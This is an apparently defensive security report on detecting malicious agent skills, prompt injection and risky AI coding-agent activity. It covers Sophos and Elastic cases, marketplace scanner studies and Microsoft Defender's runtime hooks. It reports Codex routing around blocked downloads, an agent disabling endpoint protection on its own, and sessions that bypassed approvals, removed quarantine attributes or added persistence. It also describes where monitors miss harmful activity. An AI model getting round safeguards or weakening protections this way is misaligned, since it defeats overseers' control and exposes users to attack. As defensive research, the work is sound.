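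Attackers often download malware with these two tools because both come with Windows and attract less attention than a new program would. Sophos points out that switching tools after being blocked used to be a sign of a live attacker rather than a simple script. Codex switched without anyone suggesting the tools.

The download address is more informative here than the sequence of commands. An analyst who saw that every attempt went to Python's official site could close the alert quickly, but the same sequence with an unfamiliar server would deserve much more attention. Sophos doesn't report whether Codex eventually got Python some other way, so the example doesn't show whether blocking individual tools stops a persistent agent.

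### Four days on a Mac

Elastic investigated a developer's Mac that had shown growing signs of trouble since 20 July 2026. That day, Elastic's software flagged programs for private networks and tunnels as malicious, which is a common false alarm. A Python script contacted an analytics service on 21 July, and the number of programs started by agents rose sharply the next day. The most serious activity came on 23 July, in a Claude Code session that the user had started with an option to bypass approval prompts.

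Shells running under Claude Code repeatedly requested the login page at a public web address until it responded. They then sent a username and password and requested a summary of spending. The address belonged to a free tunnel service. A computer opens a connection to such a service, which then gives a program on that computer a public address. This doesn't require opening a port in the firewall, so the program can become reachable from the internet without the network administrator knowing.

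The session also opened a second tunnel, through Cloudflare, to a program on the Mac. Finally, it installed LaunchAgents, files that tell macOS to start programs at login and can keep them running. One LaunchAgent ran a check every minute, apparently to make sure the service and its tunnels were still working.

Elastic detected stored credentials, outside connections and persistence in one session. Together these would normally suggest an intrusion, but each step also makes sense for a developer who wanted to reach a private dashboard remotely.

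| What happened under Claude Code | If it was the developer's project | If it was an intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated requests to a login page, then a login | A test of whether the dashboard was online | An attacker using a stolen password |
| A request for spending figures | The developer reading their own data | Theft of business data |
| A tunnel to a program on the Mac | Remote access for the developer | Remote access for the attacker |
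| LaunchAgents with a check every minute | A dashboard that survives a restart | Access that survives a restart |

Elastic leaves open whether this was a developer's home-made dashboard or an attack. The LaunchAgents for the server, the tunnels and the check all had names based on the same app, which fits a home-made dashboard, but an attacker could have chosen the same names. Some status messages contained the Russian word for "check", but this is weak evidence of an attack, since a Russian-speaking developer might write the same messages. The reputation of the tunnel services is also weak evidence, because both developers and attackers use them.

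Elastic recommends treating such a session as serious even if the developer wanted all of the activity. The tunnels could expose an administrative app to the internet, and the password appeared in the recorded commands, where anyone with access to the logs could read it.

### An unsigned program and its quarantine attribute

A shorter case in Elastic's account more closely resembles the malware campaigns. Claude Code, again with approval prompts off, fetched an unsigned program over an unencrypted connection. It tried to remove the program's quarantine attribute and sign it ad hoc. It also probed a shell startup file, apparently to test whether it could make something run automatically.

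If both changes succeeded, macOS would probably have let the program run without a warning. In the OpenClaw campaign, a downloaded script cleared the attributes. Here the agent tried to clear them itself, so a monitor that read only the agent's commands could have caught the attempt.

Elastic doesn't identify the program or report who wanted it. A developer trying out a colleague's unsigned tool might need the same steps, although the startup file would be harder to explain. An alert that required both an unfamiliar download and a removed attribute would have flagged this session, but an analyst would still have needed to find out why the agent did both.

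### Why process ancestry doesn't settle the question

With process ancestry, an analyst can trace a download to a shell and the shell to an agent. Agents usually work through a shell, so checking only a program's immediate parent process isn't enough. Elastic therefore has a rule that collects the identifiers of known agent processes, including OpenClaw's, and searches for them among all the recorded ancestors of a program that triggered an alert.

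An endpoint log can show which program issued a command, but not whose instruction the agent was following. Suppose one user asks an agent to install a command-line tool, and another user's agent installs malware because a skill lists it as a prerequisite. In both cases, the log may show the agent, a shell, a downloader and a new program, all under the user's account. The cases differ in the text the model read before it wrote the command, and reading text doesn't start a process. Endpoint software might record that the agent opened the skill's file, but an agent opens many files, and the record doesn't show which of them influenced the command.

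Asking the user about suspicious activity doesn't help either. Fishbein notes that if the user knew nothing about it, that used to suggest an attacker had taken over the machine. Now analysts first have to find out whether the user's agent did it.

Process ancestry can also omit the agent. In Elastic's longer case, a tunnel program first ran under a shell and later under launchd, the macOS process that starts LaunchAgents. After a restart, the program's ancestry would contain launchd but not Claude Code, so an analyst would have to find the earlier event in which the agent created the LaunchAgent. An analyst could also wrongly attribute a person's command to the agent, because a command typed into Cursor's built-in terminal will probably appear under Cursor.

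### Records that would help an investigator

The agent's own log can fill part of this gap. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring*, Claude Code can send a record of its activity to a server the organisation chooses. An identifier links each tool call to the user prompt that preceded it. The log also records whether a setting, an automatic check or the user approved the call, when the approval mode changed, and where an installed plugin came from.

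The organisation has to turn this export on, and by default it omits prompt text and tool call details. An investigator might learn that Claude Code ran a shell command and that a setting allowed it, but not what the command was. Everything in the log is also recorded under the developer who started the session, because Claude Code has no separate account.

The prompt identifier greatly narrows the search. *Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) examined 45 real coding sessions, in which 20,577 tool executions followed 2,336 exchanges between a person and an agent. Sessions averaged about 457 executions, compared with only about nine per exchange.

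The identifier attached to an agent's commands doesn't show where an instruction came from. During a prompt injection, the agent runs the attacker's command while working on its user's request, so the command carries the same identifier as the legitimate ones. An investigator also needs the text that the agent read. Claude Code can record the inputs and outputs of its tools, which may include the contents of a skill or README. Those records may also contain source code and passwords, so an organisation that keeps them has to protect them too.

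Agent logs record the command that the agent gave to the shell, but not what a downloaded script did afterwards. In the OpenClaw campaign, the step that cleared the quarantine attribute would appear only in the endpoint's records. *AgentSight* (2025) describes this division between tools that trace an agent's requests and tools that monitor the operating system. SentinelOne's product chief makes a similar complaint about conventional endpoint software in Alspach (2026), *SentinelOne’s Chris Corde On Why Traditional EDR Is ‘Flying Blind’*, though his company sells security products. An investigator needs both sets of records. Elastic's *Claude Code* documents how to send the agent's prompts, tool results and approval decisions to the same system that receives Elastic's endpoint alerts.

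*Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a system that traces the source of an instruction more directly, by recording where each value in a tool call came from. If a skill lists a fake prerequisite, this record could show that the download address came from the skill and not from the user. That would be useful evidence, but legitimate skills also supply download addresses. The system also relies on the model to report these sources, so a model misled by an attacker might report the wrong one.

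*EPISTEME* (2026) proposes that the harness refuse any command unless the model first declares what kind of action it is. The harness could then compare the declaration with what the command did. This should help when an agent declares a test but the command connects to an unknown server. It would probably help less with a fake prerequisite, because the agent could truthfully declare that it was installing a dependency.

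All these records also have to survive the attack. Malware running with the user's rights can normally change the user's files, including an agent's local history. In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026), who work for the software company JFrog, propose signed records that link a session to its results and reveal later changes, but they acknowledge that no widely adopted standard exists yet. Sending the log to another computer is a simpler precaution. Anthropic lets administrators fix where Claude Code sends its log, but they have to lock another setting to stop a developer, or presumably malware running as that developer, from switching the log off.

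### Tuning rules for agents or keeping the alerts

Better records make an alert easier to investigate, but a security team still has to decide which alerts it wants. Sophos thinks some rules need adjusting for known agents. It has already narrowed one rule, more than five years old, that looked for a way of formatting text in PowerShell commands. Attackers used the formatting to lightly disguise their commands, and agents now produce similar ones. Sophos wants other rules to keep triggering on actions such as decrypting browser credentials and writing to the startup folder, because these are risky whether a person or an agent starts them.

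Elastic judges alerts by what a program did. It treats the fact that an agent started the program as background that helps analysts work out the order of events. It advises against automatically closing alerts about passwords sent over the network, tunnels or LaunchAgents just because Claude Code or Cursor appears in the process ancestry. Elastic's own investigation supports this advice. Elastic couldn't determine from the evidence whether an attacker was involved, and a rule that trusted everything under Claude Code would have kept the analyst from investigating that possibility.

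Fishbein gives more weight to tuning and calls it the most valuable step for most security teams. One detection at one customer, triggered by a coding agent setting up a shell environment, produced 55% of all the AI-related alerts with a "critical" verdict. A team that investigates every such alert may miss the few that matter. The disagreement is mainly about priorities, because Fishbein also sees a real risk in an agent that copied a Mac's entire keychain to a temporary file.

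The harder problem is how to write the exception. The Hacker News suggests basing it on the agent's process, its working folder or the reputation of the download's source. That advice goes further than Sophos's own post, and the three options aren't equally safe:

- An exception for everything under the agent's process would cover much of the malware in these campaigns, because that malware could run under the agent too.
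- An exception for the working folder would have covered the 0DIN attack, which began with a setup script inside the project.
- The reputation of the source would separate Python's official site from an unknown server, but it could fail when attackers use a respected service. The malicious package function-color was on npm, and some OpenClaw skills linked to a public site for text snippets.

A narrower exception could require a known agent, a download from the publisher's official site and a valid signature on the file. That would probably have stopped alerts like the one for Codex and Python without exempting downloads from an attacker's server.

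Actions that disable a protection are poor candidates for any exception, even when nobody suspects an attack. Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior* describes a laboratory simulation in which an agent disabled endpoint protection to finish a routine task, with no attacker directing it. But the Codex alerts in Fishbein's data show that a detection can misfire on behavior that only resembles such an action. Where possible, a team should check whether the protection's setting changed.

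Alerts can also cover the conditions in which an agent runs. Elastic's rule *GenAI CLI Started with Unsafe Permission Bypass* triggers when someone starts an agent with its approval prompts off. Analysts who follow the rule then check whether this happened on an isolated machine or a developer's workstation, and whether the agent's skills or settings had recently changed. Fishbein found that such sessions were the main unsafe use of agents and the largest source of false alarms. Administrators can block this mode in Claude Code, which should reduce both, although developers would then have to answer more approval prompts.

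## Screening skills before they are installed

Endpoint protection raises an alert only after the agent has started running commands. A skill marketplace can act earlier because it has the skill's text and scripts before any agent reads them. Most of the known malicious skills passed through a marketplace, but instruction files in code repositories or download folders don't, so marketplace screening can't catch them.

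ClawHub has added three layers of screening since the Atomic Stealer campaign. In February 2026, OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal would scan every skill published on ClawHub. ClawHub also introduced its own scanner, ClawScan. On 1 June it announced a partnership with NVIDIA. According to Unit 42, the partnership involves documenting what each skill does and running NVIDIA's analysis tool on all of them.

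### What each kind of check examines

The simplest check is file reputation, which compares a skill with previously examined files. The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) explains that ClawHub calculates a short fingerprint of each skill's contents, called a hash, and looks it up in VirusTotal's database. If there is no match, ClawHub uploads the whole package for analysis. Changing a single character in a skill changes its hash, so the lookup identifies only exact copies.

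Static rules search a skill's text and code for suspicious patterns without running it. A rule might match an encoded command, a download that goes straight to the shell, or an attempt to read saved passwords. Rules are fast and give the same result every time, but a match doesn't show why the skill takes that action.

A language model can assess whether what a skill includes fits its purpose. For example, it can detect that a stock-price skill doesn't need an unknown program. VirusTotal's Code Insight starts with the skill's instruction file, then checks the scripts and resources it mentions, and flags instructions to disable security, among other things, according to VPNCentral's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning to block malicious ClawHub skills*. Cyber Security News' *OpenClaw Partners with VirusTotal to Secure AI Agent Skill Marketplace* reports that ClawHub blocks downloads of skills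 with a malicious verdict and puts a warning on suspicious ones.

A skill that only links to an outside page provides little evidence for any of the three checks. The package contains no program for antivirus engines to scan, and if it is new, it has no reputation. The encoded command is on the linked page, so a rule that searches the package won't match it. A language model may flag the prerequisite as unusual, but many legitimate skills also link to a page with setup instructions.

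Following a skill's links during review helps only partly, because the attacker can change the linked page afterward. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues scanned the skills on ClawHub for the security company Snyk in early February (*Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, 2026). About 2.9% of those skills relied on outside content that could later control the agent, compared with 21% of the skills they confirmed as malicious.

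### Five skills that ClawHub didn't block

Unit 42 studied ClawHub from February to May 2026, when VirusTotal and ClawScan were the main checks, and found five malicious skills that users could still download.

Two of them were the TradingView skills with a fake prerequisite. One had passed ClawHub's checks, and the other had no verdict in mid-May. File reputation couldn't have helped much because the malware was new, but a static rule or a language model could have checked for a pattern that security companies had described three months earlier.

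Another skill delivered Atomic Stealer from the original campaign's server. It got past scanners by exploiting a limit on what they process, and VirusTotal gave it a clean verdict. JFrog had publicly reported the skill in March, yet it was still available in mid-May, which the scanners' limits don't explain.

The remaining two skills contained no malware. One posed as an adviser on financial products. Each time someone used it, the agent fetched a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website and recommended them with links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list at any time. The other had agents pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet for the launch of a new token, which the operator bought first at the lowest price. To catch these two, a reviewer would have to judge whether a business scheme was honest.

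OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. The study doesn't give the number of skills examined, so it shows that known patterns could get through, but not how often. The study also ended before the NVIDIA partnership began.

### How many skills are malicious

The academic measurements produce very different numbers, mostly because they start from different samples and use different definitions of "malicious".

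Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, collected 98,380 skills in January 2026 from two registries, skills.rest and skillsmp.com. A search for suspicious patterns left 4,287 candidates. The researchers ran each one in an isolated container planted with fake credentials and recorded its network connections and file access. Two researchers then reviewed by hand the 762 that did something suspicious. They confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the collection, because these skills showed harmful behaviour when run and their design indicated intentional abuse rather than a mistake.

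This strict definition makes 157 a lower bound. Each run lasted at most 60 seconds, so an attack that waited longer went unobserved. When the researchers re-examined 413 of the unconfirmed candidates, they classed 1.9% as missed attacks. Another 93.2% contained triggers that hadn't activated in time, and the researchers didn't establish how many of those were harmful. That 1.9% rate across all 4,130 unconfirmed candidates would add about 80 malicious skills.

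In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026) examined a larger corpus of 134,934 skills from Lobehub, Skills.sh and ClawHub. Without running the skills, they processed each one with a small language model and measured which passages drew most of its attention, on the theory that a model must attend to an instruction before following it. A stronger model then judged the top five passages.

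Two of the researchers reviewed 359 flagged skills and found 131 malicious, meaning they would harm the user, the user's computer or the agent's intended operation. Of these, 82 hid their purpose behind an ordinary-looking function, and the other 49 were fairly open about it, sometimes in their names. The reviewers classed 80 more as security-testing tools and 27 as false alarms, and couldn't agree on the remaining 121. The study reports that 83% of its flags were right, but this leaves out the testing tools and the disputed skills. Counting every disputed skill as a false alarm would lower the figure to 47%.

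The stronger model found only 37 of the 82 hidden skills when it read each skill in full, compared with 68 when it read only the selected passages. Etteib and colleagues think that long stretches of harmless documentation make the harmful parts harder to detect. The 82 include only skills that at least one of the two methods flagged, so both probably missed others.

Of the 82 hidden skills, 35 stole credentials, 34 installed malware, and only 4 aimed mainly to bypass a sandbox or other safety controls. A scanner that searched only for instructions to turn off a protection would therefore miss most of the 82.

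For *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) instead collected skills that were already under suspicion. They started with public reports of malicious skills, looked for others by the same accounts and recovered deleted ones from ClawHub's history. Two researchers confirmed 703 as malicious, and 607 of these (86.3%) used a fake prerequisite. Because they didn't sample from a wider collection, their data can't be used to estimate how common malicious skills are. Two accounts published 569 of the 703 skills, so the 86.3% mostly reflects those accounts' habits.

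| Study | Where the skills came from | What counted as malicious | Number found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 skills on two registries, not including ClawHub | Harmful behaviour when run, with signs of intent | 157 |
| Etteib and colleagues | 134,934 skills on three marketplaces, including ClawHub | Content that reviewers judged harmful to the user or agent | 131, of which 82 were hidden |
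| Guo and colleagues | Public reports and related accounts on ClawHub | Code or text that two reviewers judged malicious | 703, of which 607 had a fake prerequisite |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 skills that had appeared on ClawHub by 3 February | A harmful payload confirmed by hand | 76 |

Etteib and colleagues confirmed 48 malicious skills among the 30,228 they collected from ClawHub, or 0.16%, the same as Liu's figure. The match is a coincidence, since the marketplaces and methods were different. The rate is far below the 12% that Koi found on 1 February, but ClawHub had since grown about tenfold and removed or flagged the original campaign's skills.

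Snyk's count of 76 is well below Koi's 341, although the two are only days apart. They don't necessarily conflict, because Beurer-Kellner and colleagues didn't have time to review everything their scanner had flagged.

### How many legitimate skills the scanners flag

Marketplaces' own scanners flag far more skills than researchers confirm. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) found in March that ClawHub's checks had flagged 46.8% of its skills, compared with 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory.

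The scanners also disagree about which skills are suspicious. Five of them examined the same 27,111 skills from Skills.sh. Of the 8,402 skills that at least one scanner flagged, 6,032 were flagged by only one and 33 by all five.

Holzbauer and colleagues then compared a sample of flagged skills with the GitHub projects that contained them. A skill that runs deployment commands looks less suspicious inside a project whose code and documentation are about deployment. Only 15 of the 2,887 flagged cases (0.52%) still looked suspicious after this comparison.

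That result is good evidence that many flags are false alarms, but it doesn't show that 99% of flagged skills are safe. The comparison left out ClawHub, where the largest known campaign took place and where skills have no surrounding project. An attacker can also write a project that matches a malicious skill. The researchers checked 18 projects by hand and judged all of them benign, but finding no malicious projects in a sample that small is statistically compatible with up to about 15% being malicious.

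Guo and colleagues measured both false alarms and missed attacks. They tested scanners on 3,944 malicious skills and on 4,000 popular skills from ClawHub that they treated as legitimate. They had generated most of the malicious skills themselves and checked them in a sandbox. The last column of the table applies their results to a marketplace where 16 skills in 10,000 are malicious, roughly the share that Etteib and colleagues confirmed on ClawHub.

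| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Legitimate skills flagged | Flags that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, with a language model | 98.4% | 23.4% | 0.7% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 15.5% | 0.9% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% | 26% |

Sentry's scanner would catch nearly all of the 16 malicious skills but would also flag about 2,300 legitimate ones. VirusTotal would raise about 13 flags in total and miss 12 or 13 of the malicious skills. But if 12% of skills were malicious, the share Koi found in February, about 36% of the flags from Sentry's scanner would be correct.

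VirusTotal's true rate of false alarms is probably higher than the very low rate in the benchmark, because the legitimate skills tested had already passed ClawHub's screening, which includes VirusTotal. Holzbauer and colleagues found that VirusTotal's reports flagged 36.2% of the skills it had scanned across ClawHub. Those reports also include Code Insight, whereas the benchmark apparently used only VirusTotal's antivirus engines.

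VirusTotal caught 87.9% of the 703 real malicious skills. Guo and colleagues attribute this to its engines recognising the malware that most of these skills delivered. Another likely reason is that many of the skills had been publicly reported before the test, which gave antivirus companies time to add detections for them. When VirusTotal first examined the "Yahoo Finance" skill in February, none of its engines flagged it. File reputation is therefore better at removing copies of a known skill than at stopping a new one.

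ClawHub presumably now runs SkillSpector, NVIDIA's scanner for skills. In a comparison by Etteib and colleagues, SkillSpector caught 13 of 65 malicious skills and wrongly flagged 1 of 13 benign ones. The comparison probably understates its value to ClawHub, because the researchers chose the skills from those their own methods had flagged. They also describe SkillSpector as a keyword and pattern scanner, although it can use a language model too.

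Newer detectors try to combine rules with an assessment of purpose. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses rules to collect suspicious actions from the whole package. A small language model then infers what the skill is supposed to do and assesses whether that purpose explains the actions. An organisation can run such a model on its own computers, so private code doesn't have to leave them. The detector was evaluated by its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct. A perfect score is 1. It scored 0.905 on Guo's benchmark and 0.807 on one built from the malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed. About half the skills in Guo's benchmark are malicious, so a detector can score well there and still raise mostly false alarms on a real marketplace, where malicious skills are rarer.

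A marketplace can also have people review flagged skills, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend for those with critical findings. Their scanner found critical problems in 13.4% of the skills on ClawHub. Major platforms passed 500 new skills a day in early 2026, and at that rate reviewers would have to check about 67 a day. A company could pay people to do that, but it would be a heavy load for volunteers.

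### Old malware or a new kind of attack

Guo and colleagues argue that most of the real skills they collected are conventional malware packaged as skills. They steal passwords and files, as malicious npm packages have done for years. But a malicious package usually runs during installation or when a program loads it, while a malicious skill takes effect as the agent works on a task. Reading the user's credentials can then look like part of signing in to a service.

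Trend Micro considers the manipulation of agents a critical change, and some other measurements seem to support this. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that 91% of their confirmed malicious skills used prompt injection alongside malicious code. They argue that the injected text prepares an agent to accept code that a person would normally reject. In the skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed as malicious, 84.2% of the harmful elements were in the instruction file and 8.5% were in program code.

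Yet Guo and colleagues report almost no prompt injection in their sample. Much of this contradiction comes from how the studies classify fake prerequisites. The Snyk researchers count any deceptive instruction outside a skill's stated purpose as prompt injection, which would include most fake prerequisites. Guo and colleagues classify skills with fake prerequisites mainly by the malware they deliver, although their paper also uses a fake prerequisite as an example of prompt injection.

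The attackers' goals are clearer, and most of them are old. In Liu's sample, 110 of the 157 skills downloaded and ran outside code without trying to override the agent's instructions, while only 16 tried to override the instructions without downloading and running outside code. Only 12 of Guo's 703 skills (1.7%) were meant to control the agent itself. Some of these rewrote the agent's description of its own purpose. Another added an entry to Claude Code's settings that fetched and ran the attacker's code at the start of every later session, even if the user never used the skill again. Defenders can find that entry in the settings file.

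For the malware itself, Guo's view fits the evidence better. Once Atomic Stealer is running on a Mac, it makes little difference to endpoint protection whether a person or an agent started it. Trend Micro's view is more useful for screening, because a marketplace that scans only for malicious files will miss a skill whose only harmful part is a sentence in its instructions.

Guo's sample may make the attacks look more conventional than they are, because it began with public reports, many from companies that specialise in finding malware. Such reports are less likely to include skills like the two financial schemes on ClawHub.

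### Publisher identity, signing and version pinning

Scanners examine what a skill contains, but a marketplace can also consider who published it. This could be effective against large campaigns, because a few publishers are responsible for most of the known cases. Two accounts were behind 81% of Guo's sample, and a single actor produced 54.1% of the skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed. Banning one publisher can therefore remove hundreds of skills.

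Limiting how many skills new accounts can publish could also help. Seven accounts published 386 malicious skills on 31 January 2026, and a limit of five skills per account per day would have allowed only 35. Attackers could register more accounts, but ClawHub requires a GitHub account at least a week old, so they would have to prepare the accounts in advance.

An account name is weak evidence of who published a skill. ClawHub and SkillsDirectory rely on GitHub logins, and Skills.sh doesn't authenticate publishers at all, according to Holzbauer and colleagues. Etteib and colleagues found five groups of skills whose supposedly independent authors shared attacker-controlled servers or other infrastructure.

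An attacker can also take over the address of an existing skill. Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory mostly send users to GitHub instead of storing the skills themselves. If a developer renames their GitHub account, someone else may be able to register the old name and publish something different at the same address. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills exposed to this risk, including one that users had downloaded 2,032 times. They reserved the abandoned names so that attackers couldn't take them. ClawHub avoids most of this risk because it distributes the skills itself.

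Digital signatures would address the same problem. A publisher would sign each skill with a private key, and the agent's software would reject an update signed with a different key. Someone who took over an abandoned account wouldn't have the original key. But a signature only shows who signed a skill and that nobody has altered it since. An attacker can sign a malicious skill too, and in the DeepSeek-Claw case a valid signature on GoToMeeting helped the malware avoid attention.

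With version pinning, an agent keeps using the exact version of a skill that somebody reviewed, which it can recognise by its hash. The skill for Moltbook, a social network for agents, told them to check regularly for a new version and replace their copy. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that whoever ran the site could have hijacked the agents of all its users, whom they number at 1.5 million, though they don't report that anyone did. If the agent's software enforced a pinned version, it would refuse the replacement until someone had reviewed it. However, security fixes would also have to wait for a review.

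Pinning the skill doesn't prevent changes to the page it links to. To protect against fake prerequisites, a marketplace would also have to require a checksum for every program a skill downloads, as Homebrew does for most of its official casks. The installation would then fail if an attacker replaced the program after the review. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues go further and recommend that developers put everything a skill needs in the package and leave updates to the marketplace. Either rule would let scanners examine the actual program, but would also exclude many legitimate skills that install tools from elsewhere.

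Unit 42 advises organisations to verify a skill's publisher and read its source files line by line. A company that limits its staff to a few dozen approved skills could do this and then pin the versions it has read. Doing so isn't practical for a marketplace with more than 30,000 skills, where most packages will only ever get an automated review.

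## Inspecting an agent's actions as it works

Marketplace reviewers can check a skill before anyone installs it, but they can't catch instructions the agent reads later in a README or on a page the skill links to. Security software can look for such instructions while the agent works, if the harness passes it the text. In June 2026, Microsoft added a feature that does this, AI agent runtime protection, to Defender for Endpoint, its paid security service for organisations.

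The feature uses hooks, which are points where a harness pauses and lets an outside program inspect what the agent is doing. According to Microsoft, Defender receives the user's prompt, each tool call before it runs and each tool response after the tool finishes. It scans this text for prompt injection and can block a harmful action. Defender checks only at these points, not continuously, which keeps the delay small.

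*Stopping Prompt Injection at the Endpoint*, a practitioner's account of the feature, describes the setup for GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal. A policy in the Windows registry lists the three hooks that Microsoft describes, plus one for the start of a session and one for when the agent stops. Each hook starts a small Defender program, which has up to 12 seconds to run. The policy is in a part of the registry that normally only administrators can change, so an agent with ordinary user rights can't remove the hooks.

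### What a process log leaves out

A process log can show that an agent changed the antivirus settings, but not whether the instruction came from the user or from a web page. An investigator also needs the user's prompt, to compare what the user wanted with the commands the agent ran.

A tool call shows what the agent is about to do, while there is still time to stop it. If the tool is a shell, a process log will usually contain the same command a moment later. But a harness can often edit a file or fetch a web page without starting another program, in which case the process log has no new entry.

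The tool response contains the text that the agent is about to act on. Conventional endpoint sensors may record that the agent connected to a website, but not the sentence on the page that led to its next command. But the tool has already run by the time Defender checks its response. If the tool was a shell and the command installed malware, the check on the tool call was the last chance to prevent the installation.

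Some instructions may not pass through any of the three points. A harness can add an instruction file such as CLAUDE.md to the model's input at the start of a session, and that file is neither a user's prompt nor a tool response. Microsoft says its approach catches injected instructions wherever they come from, including files and repositories, but doesn't explain how it handles a file loaded this way. Defender would still receive any tool call the file led to.

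### Which agents it covers, and what it does

Runtime protection works only on Windows. In *The next frontier in endpoint security*, Shteinberg (2026) announced it for Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI, with OpenClaw and Codex to follow. Microsoft later added support for Claude Desktop's coding mode, GitHub Copilot's desktop app, and the Claude Code and Copilot extensions for VS Code.

Microsoft added network inspection for OpenClaw and a few other programs. It scans the traffic between the agent and its model instead of using hooks. That traffic should include instruction files, because the harness has to send the model everything it is meant to read. Microsoft listed Codex under neither method, although an extension it announced in November may have changed that.

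The feature would not have protected the Macs in the Atomic Stealer campaign, because Defender can discover agents on a Mac but doesn't inspect their actions there. Discovery also covers many more types of agent than inspection does. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions when they stray from the job* (2026) reports that Microsoft was expanding discovery to 60 types. An organisation may therefore know about an agent that Defender can't yet inspect.

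Defender can block an attack, depending on a setting that is off by default. In audit mode, Defender reports what it detects and lets the agent continue. In block mode, it stops the action and notifies the user in the agent's window and through Windows. Nair (2026) writes in *Securing AI Agents With Runtime Protection Using Microsoft Defender And Intune* that block mode applies to "supported" actions, so it may not stop everything Defender detects. Tamper protection guards the setting against unauthorised changes.

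Microsoft recommends starting in audit mode on a few PCs, reviewing the alerts for one to two weeks and reporting any false alarms. Alerts in this mode have the lowest severity, "Informational", so that analysts don't treat them as active threats. A real attack during the trial could therefore succeed and leave only a low-priority alert.

The feature may still be in preview. Microsoft listed it as a public preview in June 2026, and Nair still described it as one on 7 October, when test PCs needed beta updates of Defender. Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026), dated 17 November, announced that the company was extending runtime protection for local agents on Windows. By then, Microsoft had made a separate feature, the discovery of local agents, generally available.

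### A calendar tool with an extra step

Suppose a user asks Claude Code on a Windows PC to install a calendar tool. The agent fetches the tool's setup page, which lists ordinary steps along with an instruction to exclude the tool's folder from antivirus scanning, supposedly to make calendars sync faster. The agent prepares to comply. The table shows what a monitor would receive at each point.

| Inspection point | What the monitor receives | What it can infer |
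|---|---|---|
| User's prompt | A request to install a calendar tool | The user hasn't mentioned antivirus settings |
| First tool call | A request to fetch the setup page | This is normal for an installation |
| Tool response | The page's text, with the step that excludes the folder | The idea comes from the page |
| Second tool call | A command that would add the exclusion | The agent is about to weaken a protection |

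A block could be justified because the command's effect doesn't match the purpose of the request. The user never mentioned the step, but that isn't enough on its own, because users rarely mention the libraries that an installation needs either. A calendar tool might not work without a library, but it has no obvious need for an exclusion, which stops Defender from scanning anything in the folder, including files that arrive later. The case for a block is stronger because the tool response shows that a web page introduced the step.

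A monitor could block the agent when a tool returns the page containing the malicious step, or when the agent makes a second tool call to carry that step out. At the first point, the monitor has to recognise the step as malicious from its wording alone. At the second, the agent's intended action is clear, but the model has already read the page and may look for another way to follow it, so the monitor would have to catch each new attempt. In a case where no attacker was involved, Codex kept trying other methods when Sophos's software blocked its attempts to download Python.

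Windows would normally show the user a UAC prompt before the exclusion took effect, but the prompt identifies only the program requesting administrator rights, not the web page that led to the request.

Microsoft doesn't document whether Defender compares commands with the user's request in this way. Its documentation describes scanning the text at each point for prompt injection, and its June release notes also mention "unsafe agent actions" without defining them. Microsoft describes a closer equivalent for agents that organisations build in Copilot Studio, its cloud service. According to Microsoft (2026), Defender checks each tool call from these agents before it runs, so defenders can assess whether the action fits its intended use and the organisation's policy.

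According to Help Net Security, a newer Microsoft feature called Dynamic Permissions would give an agent only the authority an approved task needs, and only for as long as the task needs it. Permission to install a calendar tool presumably wouldn't include permission to change antivirus settings, however convincing the setup page was. A person or program still has to work out what each task needs, which is also why Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy is hard to apply to agents.

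### Legitimate requests with the same step

Now suppose the user asks the agent to speed up a software project's builds, and the build tool's official guide recommends excluding the project folder from antivirus scans. The monitor receives nearly the same text and command. This time the exclusion serves the user's purpose, although the user still hasn't mentioned antivirus software.

A monitor that blocked every exclusion would interrupt this user, but one that accepted any exclusion with a plausible reason would also accept the calendar page's claim about faster syncing. Distinguishing the two cases requires knowing whether the guide comes from the tool's developer and whether scanning slows the builds, and neither fact is in the text that the monitor receives.

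Broad instructions can also make the comparison less useful. A user who tells an agent to install a tool and follow its setup page has, on a literal reading, approved every step on the page. Much the same is true of a user who installs a skill.

In doubtful cases, the monitor could ask the user. Sysdig, a security company, sells a competing product that can allow an action, block it or hold it for the user's approval, according to Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents* (2026). For the calendar tool, it would be most useful for the monitor to tell the user that a web page had proposed the exclusion and ask whether they wanted it. The UAC prompt doesn't provide that information, but providing it would help only if such questions were rare enough for people to keep reading them.

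### Harm inside a program the agent starts

A hook relays the command an agent gives to a tool, but not what the resulting program does. In the DeepSeek-Claw attack, the command only installed a package, and the installed program then disabled AMSI and ETW within its own process.

The same gap would apply to TrojanPony, even though it targets Claude Code, which Defender's hooks cover. The hooks could have passed on the skill's text and the agent's own command, but not the command that added the exclusions, because the malicious library ran it. The mismatch in the example would also disappear if the calendar tool's installer added the exclusion itself, because the user asked for an installation and the agent would be running an installer.

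Sysdig's product combines information from the harness with records from the operating system's kernel, and the company claims it can stop a process that breaks the organisation's policy. Help Net Security repeats Sysdig's early finding that the kernel records about seven processes for every action in an agent's log. This is a vendor's figure, and most of those processes are probably routine, but it suggests how much activity can follow a single tool call.

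Microsoft's customers have to rely on Defender's ordinary sensors for that later activity. An alert from runtime protection includes the process tree, so an analyst can start with the suspicious text and then look at the programs around it. This helps only if Defender found the text suspicious.

### How accurate the monitor has to be

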